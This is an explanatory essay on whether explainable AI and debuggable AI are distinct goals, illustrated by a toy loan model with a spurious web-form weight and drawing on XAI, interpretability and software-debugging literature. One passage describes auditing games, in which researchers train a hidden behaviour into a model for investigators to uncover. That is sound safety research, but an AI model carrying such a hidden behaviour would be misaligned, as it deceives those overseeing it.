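# Explainable AI and debuggable AI: whether they are different goals, and what each requires

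## What the terms mean, with one refused loan as the example

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to research and products meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The term doesn't specify which people, or why they want to understand the outputs. Debuggable AI is a newer and less precisely defined term. *Debuggability* is the degree to which engineers can reproduce a failure in a system, trace it to a cause, repair it and check the repair for side effects. Both terms address the same difficulty, which is that nobody writes down the rules that most current AI systems use to turn an input into an output. These systems are machine-learning models, and a training procedure sets their internal numbers from examples. Researchers disagree about whether the two terms describe one goal, and a very small model makes it easier to see what the disagreement might be about.

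Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever the applicant's score is zero or more, and computes the score like this:

score = 2 × (income above 30,000, in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments) − 4 × (1 if the application came through web form B, otherwise 0) + 1

The multipliers are the model's *weights*. A training program, not the lender, used records of past loans to pick the values that best predicted who would default. Now an applicant who earns 40,000 and has never missed a payment applies through form B.

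| Term | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 30,000 | 1 | +2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Form B | 1 | −4 |
| Constant | | +1 |
| Score | | −1 |

The lender refuses her. Without the form B term she scores 3 and gets the loan.

The choice of form does not affect whether a person repays. It predicts default in the lender's records only because, let us suppose, a past marketing campaign steered many risky borrowers to form B. A pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it is usually called a *spurious correlation*.

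Three people might now ask why the model refused the applicant. A scientist wants to know how the model computes its scores, and the equation is a complete answer whether or not its weights are sensible. An engineer wants to fix the fault, so she needs to know about the form B term, how it got there, and what else will change if she removes it. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified. A *justification* gives reasons showing that a decision was acceptable by some standard, such as the lender's own policy or the law. The lender could show her every weight without answering her question, because the weights explain what caused the decision but contain no standard for judging it. In a model this small, one number, the −4, gives all three most of what they need, which is probably why their requests are so easy to confuse.

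We can see the −4 because the model has four numbers and each belongs to something with a name. A large neural network has billions of weights, and most connect intermediate quantities that nobody has labelled. These quantities are hard to label because a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) often responds to several unrelated things.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much the number of terms matters. They treated an image classifier as a network that extracts features and a final layer that adds them up with weights, much as the loan score does. In a standard classifier, that layer uses 2,048 features for each kind of object. They refitted it with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which left about 20 features per object and lowered accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24%. Then they showed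 untrained people five of an unnamed object's features, with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would match most strongly to that object. People picked correctly 63.02% of the time with the short list and 35.61% with the long one, compared with 33.33% for guessing. Shortening the list helped a lot, but 63% on a three-way choice is still much less reliable than reading the loan equation, and the 20 remaining features are themselves the output of a network that nobody has read.

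### Words for explanations and for what is inside a model

*Interpretability* is the study of how models work and how people can understand their behaviour. Many writers use the term interchangeably with *explainability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as the effort to understand "what models learn and why they behave as they do".

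The loan model needs no separate explainer. For a model that nobody can read directly, researchers often produce a *post hoc explanation*, one made after training, usually by a separate method. The most common kind is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The points column in the table above is a feature attribution, calculated directly from the loan equation. Larger models need additional methods to produce one. LIME makes many small variations on a single input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model, similar to the loan equation, that holds only near that input. SHAP averages the difference that each feature makes over the possible combinations of the other features. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Barez and colleagues point out that all of these identify which inputs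 matter but leave out the computation between input and output.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For instance, with another 5,000 of income, the applicant would have scored exactly zero and got her loan.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A letter telling the applicant that her income counted against her would be unfaithful, since her income added two points. Anyone can check the letter's claim in this example. With a neural network, the explanation is often the only thing a person can read, and checking it takes an experiment.

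That experiment is usually an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input, a weight or an internal activation (the number a component produces while it processes an input) to see what the change causes. Striking out the form B term and recomputing the score was an intervention on a weight. Interventions are central to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal components and how they cause its behaviour. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and establishes cause and effect by intervening, since a correlation between an internal signal and an output could have many causes.

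A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, said to produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some components locate an earlier "A", and others pick out what followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even this well-known case covers only part of the route from input to output, because it leaves out how the model recognises that a pattern is repeating. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, whereas a single neuron mixes several.

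### How software engineers debug

In ordinary software a *failure* is wrong behaviour that somebody can observe, and a *fault* is the defect that produces it. (Terminology varies. Ko, in *Debugging*, a textbook chapter, keeps "fault" for the bad internal state that a defect creates while the program runs. Glinz (2014), in *Debugging*, a set of university lecture slides, treats "defect" and "fault" as the same thing and allows for faults outside the code, which suits trained models better.) The work has four steps:

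1. Reproduce the failure, and cut the triggering input down to what matters.
2. Locate the fault.
3. Repair it.
4. Run the failing case again, and then the older tests, to see that nothing else broke.

The first step can save a lot of searching. In Glinz's example from the Mozilla browser, printing a web page caused a crash. Repeatedly halving the page took twelve steps to reduce 896 lines of code to the single line that caused the crash.

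For the rest, Glinz uses a tiny program that should sort the numbers a user types in. It sorts −5, 0 and −9 correctly, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. To check whether it prints the wrong variables, Glinz skips the input and sorting and sets the two values by hand. The program then prints 11 and 14, so the printing is fine. Next he has the program show what its sorting routine receives. The routine gets a length of three for a list of two numbers, so it also sorts a stray zero from the memory just after the list. Subtracting one from the length fixes the failure.

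The stray zero was also there in the first run. When none of the other numbers is greater than zero, it sorts to the end, where the program never prints it. A fault can therefore remain in a program for a long time without causing a failure, and the same is true of the loan model. An applicant on 60,000 with a clean record who uses form B scores 3 and gets her loan, so nobody has any reason to look at the form B term.

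In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) counts something as the cause of a failure only once changing it has made the failure go away. Reading the code may reveal errors, and comparing good runs with bad ones may reveal anomalies, but neither counts as the cause until it passes this test. In his words, "The proof of the error is in the fix." Programs are unusually well suited to this test because an engineer can run the same program again with one thing changed. Successful debugging produces what Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, calls a diagnosis, a theory that explains the failure already seen and predicts that it will disappear after the fix.

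Zeller also separates causes from errors. Removing the form B term reverses the refusal, and so does adding 5,000 to the applicant's income. Both count as causes because changing either one changes the outcome, but running the model again can't show that one is a fault and the other is the lender's policy working as intended. Someone has to state what the lender ought to count. Without a formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and people must decide whether they wanted the surprise. An engineer therefore needs a standard, as the applicant does, but it need not be the same one, since the lender's specification might permit a refusal that the law forbids.

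### What changes when the program is trained

Each of the four steps is harder in a trained model, mostly because, as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The −4 came from training, not from a programmer at the lender. Someone who read the training program line by line would find no errors, because it did exactly what its designers intended.

The search therefore has to cover more places. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, lists three places where a bug may lie: the data, the training program, and the framework of ready-made code underneath it. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) lists the same three and defines a machine-learning bug as a deficiency that may make a component's behaviour differ from the required behaviour. This definition again depends on somebody having stated the requirement. The lender's fault lies in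 the data, even though every record may be correct. People did apply through form B, and they did default. Checking for wrong entries would find nothing, because the fault comes from which borrowers the campaign sent to which form.

Faults can also lie in the weights. In an experiment from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers corrupted one block of weights in a copy of a 27-billion-weight language model. They told the model that part of its copy was damaged, in the way a failing memory chip might damage it, and left it to find out where and how. The model compared the largest weight with the typical one in each matrix (a grid of weights), and one matrix stood out by an order of magnitude. It capped the outsized values, and the copy's accuracy on problems it had not seen before rose significantly. Smaller models from the same family failed at the task. This is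 debugging in a fairly full sense, and it required no explanation of what the damaged matrix computes. It worked because random damage leaves an obvious statistical mark. The same check would not find a weight that encodes a spurious correlation, because training produced that weight in the same way as all the others.

Retraining a model to fix a fault can change many weights at once, so there are more possible side effects to check for. It can also reverse the fault instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues found an example in a model that detects toxic online comments. An earlier version had treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers trained a new version to stop this. When Wong and colleagues reduced the new version's final layer to a short list of features, the same words counted as strong evidence that a comment was harmless.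 Adding "christianity" to the end of one insult lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just under the 0.5 threshold for toxicity. The insults they print all started within 0.02 of that threshold, so these examples show the direction of the new fault better than its size.

Nobody has a list of the faults in a trained model, so it is hard to tell how many a method has missed. Researchers therefore plant faults themselves. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to discover it. With the loan model, that would mean adding the form B term and giving the model to colleagues without telling them about it.

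### Where the names come from

People wanted explanations from AI systems before these terms existed. Early systems worked by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but Gunning and Aha judge in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these traces fell short of what users needed. *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2004, when Michael van Lent and colleagues used it for software that could explain the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, with making the abbreviation popular.

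DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha say that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of programme slides, lists questions such a user might ask, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?", and describes an explanation as something that justifies the system's decision to the user. The programme could have offered something to the scientist, the engineer and the applicant, though its evaluation plan listed correcting errors, the part relevant to the engineer, under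 "extra credit".

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, an explanation method that was drawing growing scepticism. The first explicit definition, in 2021, compared the work to that of a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of the term, the widest of which covers the whole field of interpretability.

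The term "debugging" came from software engineering. Researchers held a workshop on debugging machine-learning models at a large conference in 2019. In December of that year, *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) described model debugging as an emerging discipline of finding and fixing problems in such systems, and used a model of credit default as its example. Wong and colleagues put "debuggable" in the title of a 2021 paper. They presented debugging as a "more actionable intermediate goal" for interpretability than a complete account of how a model decides, and aimed to build tools that help designers uncover unexpected behaviour. That aim is narrower than a software engineer's because it doesn't include fixing the problem.

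## Whether the two names describe one goal

Some researchers think explaining a model and debugging it are the same goal. Others treat them as separate goals that share some tools. A third view is that neither is a goal in itself, and that people should decide what they want from a system and then use whatever achieves it.

### The argument that explaining is debugging

*Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves*, an unsigned slide deck that cites research up to 2022, sets out the first view as a short argument:

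1. Anyone who can debug a system understands it.
2. Debugging means detecting and fixing a system's mistakes.
3. Explainable machine learning aims to get an end user to understand a model.
4. Therefore, explainable machine learning is model debugging.

This is appealing because it gives a vague goal a definite test. People can feel that they understand a model when they don't, but they can check whether a repair works. The author also wants a "debugging unit" that checks each new version of a model before release, much as software companies run automatic tests on new code. It would replace the sort of manual search described at the start of the deck, where a Go player found a "big weakness" in the program AlphaGo by playing against it all day. To choose the unit's explanation methods, the author proposes trying every new method on the same few problems, such as spurious correlations and wrong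 labels in the training data.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, though. Under premise 1, anyone who can debug a model understands it. To equate the two abilities, the author also needs the reverse, that anyone who understands a model can debug it, but the slides contain no argument for that. Late in the slides, the author asks how anyone could debug a system whose concepts they do not understand, but this only restates premise 1.

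Premise 1 is doubtful too. Suppose the lender's engineer retrains the loan model on different random samples of old loans until one version approves the woman who used form B. The engineer has detected a mistake and made it go away, which is all that premise 2 requires, without learning anything about form B. The language model that repaired its own corrupted weights is a better example of debugging, since it did locate the damage, but the repair didn't require understanding the damaged matrix either.

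A defender could fairly reply that blind retraining isn't debugging as software engineers use the word, because nobody traced the failure to a cause. But an engineer who traces the refusal back to form B has understood one fault, which is much less than understanding the model. She may not know why a missed payment takes off three points, and she could repair a fault in a network with billions of weights and still know almost nothing about the rest of it.

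The reverse claim, that understanding a model brings the ability to repair it, doesn't always hold either. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, describe a company that detects drivers' facial expressions from video. It trained one model to detect smiles and another, on the same videos, to detect raised cheeks. Heatmaps showed that both models relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. The engineers could see what was wrong with the cheek detector, but the heatmaps didn't show them how to fix it. One way the company dealt with such correlations was to redesign the system, using separate networks for signs such as closed eyes and yawns and a simple model to combine their outputs. The heatmaps also didn't settle what counted as a fault, since the company was happy for the smile detector to rely on the mouth.

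The premises also describe different people. In premises 1 and 2, the person who understands the system also fixes it, and the deck's diagram of the debugging unit shows a developer. Premise 3 is about an end user. A later slide gives "ML researcher" and "lay person" as examples of end users, so the author may mean anyone who uses an explanation tool. If so, the argument could be about developers throughout, but its conclusion would cover only explanations made for developers. It would not cover explanations for the refused applicant, who cannot retrain the lender's model however well she understands it.

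If someone can trace and repair a fault, that is good evidence that they understand the part of the model involved, and better evidence than their own opinion. But a tool can help people find faults without explaining much about the model. The deck's example is Guided BackProp, which produces saliency maps. These maps hardly change when researchers replace the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, so they can't contain much information about what those layers compute. Yet the method is effective at detecting spurious signals when they are stark.

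### Two cultures of explanation

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that the field has suffered from treating incompatible goals as one. They divide it into RED XAI, which helps developers examine and correct models, and BLUE XAI, which serves the people who use a model or live with its decisions. RED stands for research, explore and debug. BLUE takes one letter from each of "responsible", "legal", "trust" and "ethical". The colours also refer to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

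| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on data; exploring and debugging models | Responsible models; legal and ethical issues; trust in predictions |
| Time of use | Mostly during training | Mostly once the model is making predictions |
| Audience | Developers, AI researchers and other expert users | Lay users, customers, patients |
| Desired qualities | Faithful to the model and data; actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

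The two are most likely to conflict in the last row. If the loan model had 300 inputs, a letter naming the three largest factors might suit most applicants, but an engineer looking for an unexpected input such as form B would also want to see the other 297.

Biecek and Samek's complaint is that researchers judge RED work by BLUE standards. Reviewers ask for studies with ordinary users even when a method is for specialists and no ordinary user will ever see its output, which makes such methods hard to publish. They trace the confusion to five beliefs that they consider fallacies:

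- Models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes. (They reply that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that a transparent model can still be wrong.)
- There is a single best explanation method, and researchers only need to find it.
- Each decision has a true explanation that a method should approximate.
- A user study is the ultimate test of an explanation method.
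- Explanations exist to increase users' trust.

The third of these matters most for debugging. Researchers sometimes score an explanation of a tumour detector by how well its heatmap matches the outline that a doctor drew around the tumour. A poor match may mean that the explanation method is bad, or that the method is good and the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, which a developer needs to know. Penalising every mismatch would therefore give a low score to a method that correctly revealed a fault in the model.

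The RED and BLUE division only roughly matches the one between debuggable and explainable AI. Biecek and Samek call both halves explainable AI, and they put scientific uses of explanation in the RED half, such as the discovery of a new class of antibiotics and a study of what the chess program AlphaZero learned. The scientist and the engineer who asked about the loan would therefore both count as RED, even though the scientist is content with a complete equation that contains a bad weight and the engineer is not. Biecek and Samek simplified to two cultures, rather than five or ten, because two are easier to remember, and they accept that many applications involve both.

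Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) draw the distinction differently in the "Debugging versus explanation" section of *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. They regard saliency maps and similar outputs as superficial hints about how a model works, useful for debugging but hardly explanations. They think a real explanation has to connect with what its recipient already knows, and they cite an interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, replied that a proper answer would depend on the interviewer's background.

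Their example is a model that recognises objects in a scene. A map of the areas that contributed most to its output would not help a lay person understand why it had mistaken one object for another, but it might help a researcher work around the problem. In this case, the researchers added a step that adjusted the model's confidence using a database of facts about how things relate. Atakishiyev and colleagues make an exception for systems built from explicit rules, which can show an end user how the system reached a prediction. The loan equation is a similar case. So the separation they describe may depend on the model being opaque. An engineer and a user can both work from the text of a readable model, but they need different substitutes for that text when the model is unreadable.

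### Whether a different audience means a different goal

Most attempts to sort out the field begin with who is asking. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, describe four communities. Developers want to test and improve their applications, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers and journalists, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or help justifying what they did. (The same researchers had earlier listed six roles, which separated, for example, the person who makes a decision from the person it affects and from the people whose data trained the model.)

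Preece and colleagues connect these communities to an old distinction in software engineering between *verification*, which means checking that engineers built the system right, and *validation*, which means checking that they built the right system. They suggest, "at risk of overgeneralising", that developers and theorists care more about verification, and users and ethicists more about validation. On this account, developers would mostly want to see inside the model, while users would do better with explanations produced afterwards, such as similar examples from the training data.

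The form B fault doesn't fit this pairing very well. The training program worked as designed, so in that sense the lender built the system right. It built the wrong system, which makes this a validation problem, and yet the engineer is the one who has to find and fix it. Preece and colleagues have a good name for this sort of fault, an "unknown known", meaning something outside the system's scope that people elsewhere know. The lender's marketing department knew about the campaign all along. (Biecek and Samek, confusingly, use "validation" for developers' work.)

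People also fall into several groups at once. Preece and colleagues imagine a criminologist who builds a prediction tool, uses it in her own research and worries about its effects on society. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues interviewed people with different roles and found that the groups were not always clearly distinct. It also describes the five groups in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard, which include accident investigators and expert witnesses. An accident investigator needs to trace a failure to its cause, much as an engineer does, but may have no part in repairing it.

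One objection to dividing goals by audience is that different people can want the same thing in different forms. Preece and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the communities' concerns as "broadly compatible" and propose a single explanation with layers that each recipient could open as needed. If a wildlife camera labelled an animal as a gorilla, one layer would show which parts of the image mattered, another would identify the gorilla features those parts correspond to, and a third would give evidence that the system doesn't label humans as gorillas.

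In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh and colleagues arrange people's needs in levels instead of by job. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) gives examples from each level: seeing how features influence an output is a task, debugging and legal compliance are objectives, and trust and understanding are the goals they serve. Suresh and colleagues looked for these needs in 58 papers and found building trust in 26 and understanding the model in 16. If this arrangement is right, the engineer and the applicant have different objectives that serve a common goal.

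Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give another reason not to rely on audience. They distinguish between explanations that come from the process that made the decision and outside guesses that happen to fit. They think a plausible guess may be enough when a service robot surprises its owner, and may even be preferable if the owner is more likely to accept it. But they consider it vital to know which kind of explanation one has when correcting faults or ensuring legal compliance. They therefore group legal compliance with debugging, whereas Biecek and Samek group it with simple explanations for lay users.

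The objection works against sorting goals by audience, but it doesn't show that there is only one goal, because "understanding" can cover almost anything a person might ask about a model. A more informative test is whether someone can do one job without the other. If the lender removes form B from the model and reconsiders nobody, it has repaired the fault, but the applicant still has no explanation for her refusal. If it tells her the whole truth about form B and changes nothing, she has a faithful explanation, but the same fault will affect the next applicant. By this test, explaining and debugging are different goals, even though the −4 is useful for both.

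Showing that a decision was acceptable is also a separate goal. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman recalls the students in England who learned that an algorithm had set their exam scores partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The algorithm was simple, and the students protested because they understood how it worked. Newman also compares the aims of explainable AI in documents from engineering, from DARPA's programme and from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Assurance that a system does its job was an aim in all three. Only the engineers stressed control over the system, and only the Royal Society stressed that people should have some agency in decisions.

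### Neither as an end in itself

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property of a model amounts to interpretability. She also points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to another end, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. They could often describe that end without mentioning interpretability, and may be able to reach it without interpreting anything, so she objects to treating interpretability as the problem itself rather than as one possible solution.

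Suppose the lender wants to check that the choice of web form never decides a loan. It can take last year's applications, switch the form on each, run the model again and count the decisions that change. The same test would work on a network with billions of weights, without anyone having to inspect them.

Krishnan adds that a causal account of a network often gives the wrong kind of answer anyway. She compares it to the reply of a person who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes which neurons fired (quoted in *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's 2021 summary of Krishnan's paper).

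Her argument is about interpretability, but much the same reasoning applies to debugging. The lender wants a repaired model as a means to sound loan decisions, and it could also get those by sending every form B application to a loan officer, or by replacing the model with a simpler one that doesn't take the form as input.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They reply that understanding may be valuable in itself, and that it may also be useful for so many purposes that it makes sense to pursue it directly, as people do with money. The comparison is helpful because people save money before they know what they will need to buy. The lender can test the form's effect only after somebody has thought of the form. Biecek and Samek similarly urge developers to explore models for "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has yet thought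 to look for.

Krishnan's advice therefore seems right whenever people can turn their goal into a test, but it is less helpful with faults that nobody suspects. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability. The strength of her critics' reply depends on the empirical question of whether inspecting a model reveals unsuspected faults.

### Who uses explanations in practice

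For some years the standard evidence on this came from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most said they struggled to debug poor performance, and they hoped explanations would help them see why a model failed on certain inputs or which features they could drop. Some also needed explanations for regulators, auditors or customers.

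The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. The most common users were machine-learning engineers, who mainly used them to check, before releasing a model, that it had learned something sensible. Of the eight deployments in the paper's table of selected deployments, five served engineers and three served professionals who worked with the model's output (loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people the decisions affected.

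The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some could leak private data. The explanations also tended to expose spurious correlations, which helped the engineers but were not something they wanted customers to see. An insurance company had hoped to tell each driver which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy. The method was no use for this because it kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everybody's price. Bhatt and colleagues note that this could still be useful for finding outliers in the data.

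These findings support the idea that explainable AI, as organisations practised it then, was largely a debugging aid. They don't show that most engineers debug with explanations, because Bhatt and colleagues chose the second group to learn how organisations had deployed explanations. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) chose people by their job instead. They interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the software that recommends articles to readers. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one interviewee thought that engineers on the team "probably" used feature attribution.

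The organisations debugged their recommenders mostly by hand. One engineer checked what the model gave a few users, and another looked at a user's past behaviour and the behaviour of similar users. Three had built dashboards so that editors could see what the recommender was doing. At one organisation, the recommender had attached an article about Holocaust Memorial Day to a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue, and the editors warned that the pairing might be inappropriate. The editors were finding faults, although they were not developers and had no interest in the model's internals. Several organisations were doubtful about offering explanations to readers. One interviewee recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year.

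Developers do say they want explanations. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports three online surveys. In the first, 212 people rated their need for explanations of various kinds of software. Participants with a computing background wanted fewer explanations of ordinary programs than other people did, but about as many for software with AI in it. The second survey showed LIME and SHAP to 17 people who studied computer science or worked in software, data science or research. About as many found the methods helpful as saw no immediate benefit.

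For the third survey, Weber damaged a well-known dataset of California house prices in two ways. He replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000, and he swapped the labels on the columns for longitude and number of households. He then asked 21 people to use LIME and SHAP to judge whether the system worked as intended. They generally felt they understood the model and found the explanations plausible. Two of them found one of the faults using SHAP, and one person found a fault using LIME.

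Fourteen of the 21 participants were students, and Weber did not compare the group with people searching without the tools, so we can't tell from the survey whether LIME and SHAP helped slightly or not at all. The survey does show that people can feel they understand a model without being able to find its faults, which is the best reason to take the slide deck's test seriously. Experience seemed to matter in the second survey, where half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit for finding faults and the less experienced were unsure or sceptical. Weber suspects that experienced developers already have an idea of what might be wrong and use the explanation to confirm it.

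## Debugging as the goal

Researchers who study trained models disagree about what debugging includes. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language software, found that some researchers stop once they have identified the cause of a model's errors, while others also require a fix. Some researchers use "bug" to mean a mistake in the code, while others use it to mean a test error that is especially damaging or hard to explain.

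People who treat debugging as the goal of interpretability usually count fixing the problem as part of debugging, since a working repair is their main reason for looking inside a model. The most demanding version of this view also requires the engineer to prove that the repair worked. A more modest version requires only that methods that look inside a model be at least as useful for debugging as methods that don't.

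### Somani's three requirements

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, gave the most explicit statement of the demanding version of this view in January 2026, in a post written for LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. LessWrong's moderation system automatically rejected the post, so neither an editor nor the forum's readers have vouched for it.

Somani was responding to a dispute between researchers who want to understand networks completely (Leo Gao, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*) and those who want interpretability to help with today's safety problems (Neel Nanda, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). He thought the dispute persisted because the field had never agreed on what would count as success, and he proposed debuggability as the standard.

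Somani's requirements all concern a bounded set of inputs, D, which the engineer states in advance. He describes them in words, but they are easier to examine in symbols. Let f be the model, let B(f, x) mean "f shows the unwanted behaviour on input x", and let M(x) mean "the suspected mechanism is active on x".

1. *Localisation.* For every x in D, B(f, x) is true if and only if M(x) is true.
2. *Intervention.* The engineer changes the mechanism, which gives a repaired model f′. For every x in D, B(f′, x) is false, and f′(x) = f(x) wherever B(f, x) was already false.
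3. *Certification.* The engineer proves both statements for every x in D, instead of checking a sample.

Localisation fails if the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive, or if the mechanism is active without producing the behaviour. Somani wants engineers to search for both kinds of counterexample and, where possible, to produce the inputs that trigger them.

He also lists what he is not promising. He doesn't expect anyone to translate a whole network back into a readable program, because networks compute with continuous quantities and spread one idea over many components. He doesn't think each failure has a single true cause. He rules out any proof that a large model will never produce harmful output, because there are too many possible inputs. He compares the task to work on a web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular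 routines in it handle memory safely.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that shows why a single cause may not exist. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and always outputs x₂. It combines the outputs of six parts with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One part computes x₂ by itself. Two other parts compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which combine to give x₂. These two circuits share no parts, yet each matches the whole network on all four possible inputs, so proving that one is correct would give a researcher no grounds for rejecting the other.

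Somani thinks debugging needs formal methods because his requirements are claims about every input in D, and testing a sample of inputs can refute such a claim but can't prove it. One suitable tool is an *SMT solver*, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To check a repair, the engineer gives the solver a description of the repaired model and the condition that some x in D still produces the unwanted behaviour. If no such x exists, the repair holds throughout D. Otherwise, the solver returns one, which gives the engineer a new failing case to work on.

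### What counts as a side effect

The loan model is small enough to check completely. Let D be the 72 applications with an income from 20,000 to 60,000 in steps of 5,000, zero to three missed payments, and one of the lender's two forms, A or B. The engineer repairs the model by deleting the form B term, and the woman the lender refused now gets her loan.

The repair also changes a refusal to an approval for a man who earns 25,000, has never missed a payment and used form B. His income is half a unit below 30,000, which takes one point off his score, so the score rises from −4 to 0. Nobody had complained about his refusal, and the engineer may not have thought about people like him. His approval could be a side effect of the repair or the correction of a second mistake.

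Running both versions of the model on all of D doesn't settle the matter. The old model approved 5 of the 36 form B applications. The new one approves 15, with the same incomes and payment histories as the 15 that it approves through form A. No form A decision changes. Ten decisions are therefore different, and the number of good changes depends on what the lender requires:

| The lender's requirement | Corrections | Side effects |
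|---|---|---|
| Approve the woman who complained and change nothing else | 1 | 9 |
| The form must never decide a loan | 10 | 0 |
| The form must never decide a loan, and nobody earning under 30,000 may have one | 9 | 1 |

The repaired model is the same in every row. In the last row, the only side effect is the loan to the man who earns 25,000. But the old model already approved people like him when they used form A, so under this rule it had a second fault, which the form B term partly hid.

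Localisation also depends on how the engineer describes the failure. If the unwanted behaviour is "refuses the applicant", the form B term fails both halves of the test, because the model refuses some people for missed payments and approves a form B applicant who earns 60,000 and has a clean record. If the behaviour is "scores the applicant four points lower than form A would", the term passes on all 72 applications.

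If the engineer retrained the model without the form B column instead of deleting the term, the other numbers would probably change too. If the constant fell from 1 to 0, the model would refuse three form A applications that it used to approve. Under Somani's rule that nothing else may change, these refusals would be damage. A lender that only wanted the form to stop affecting decisions might accept the refusals, particularly if the retrained model predicted defaults better.

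Under Somani's rule, the old model's behaviour counts as correct unless someone has marked it as a failure. Software engineers make a similar assumption when they rerun old tests after a fix, but somebody wrote those tests to describe what the program should do. Nobody chose most of a trained model's behaviour, so its old decisions are a weaker guide to what it should do.

A solver can't supply the missing requirement. Under Hadad and colleagues' definition of a verification problem, somebody must give the solver the network, the inputs to consider and a description of the unsafe outputs. Whether a change counts as debugging also depends on what the lender requires. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes debugging, which fixes a model that misbehaves, from editing, in which experts change a model to improve or extend it.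 Deleting the form B term is debugging if the form was already supposed to be irrelevant under the lender's policy, and editing if the lender has just changed its mind.

### Whether a repair needs a proof

Programmers rarely prove that a fix is correct. After a fix like the one in Glinz's sorting example, most would only rerun the old tests. Chrome's engineers fix bugs in the same way, including bugs in routines that nobody has verified. If debugging required such proof, very little software would count as debuggable, and it would be odd to hold neural networks to a standard that conventional software doesn't meet.

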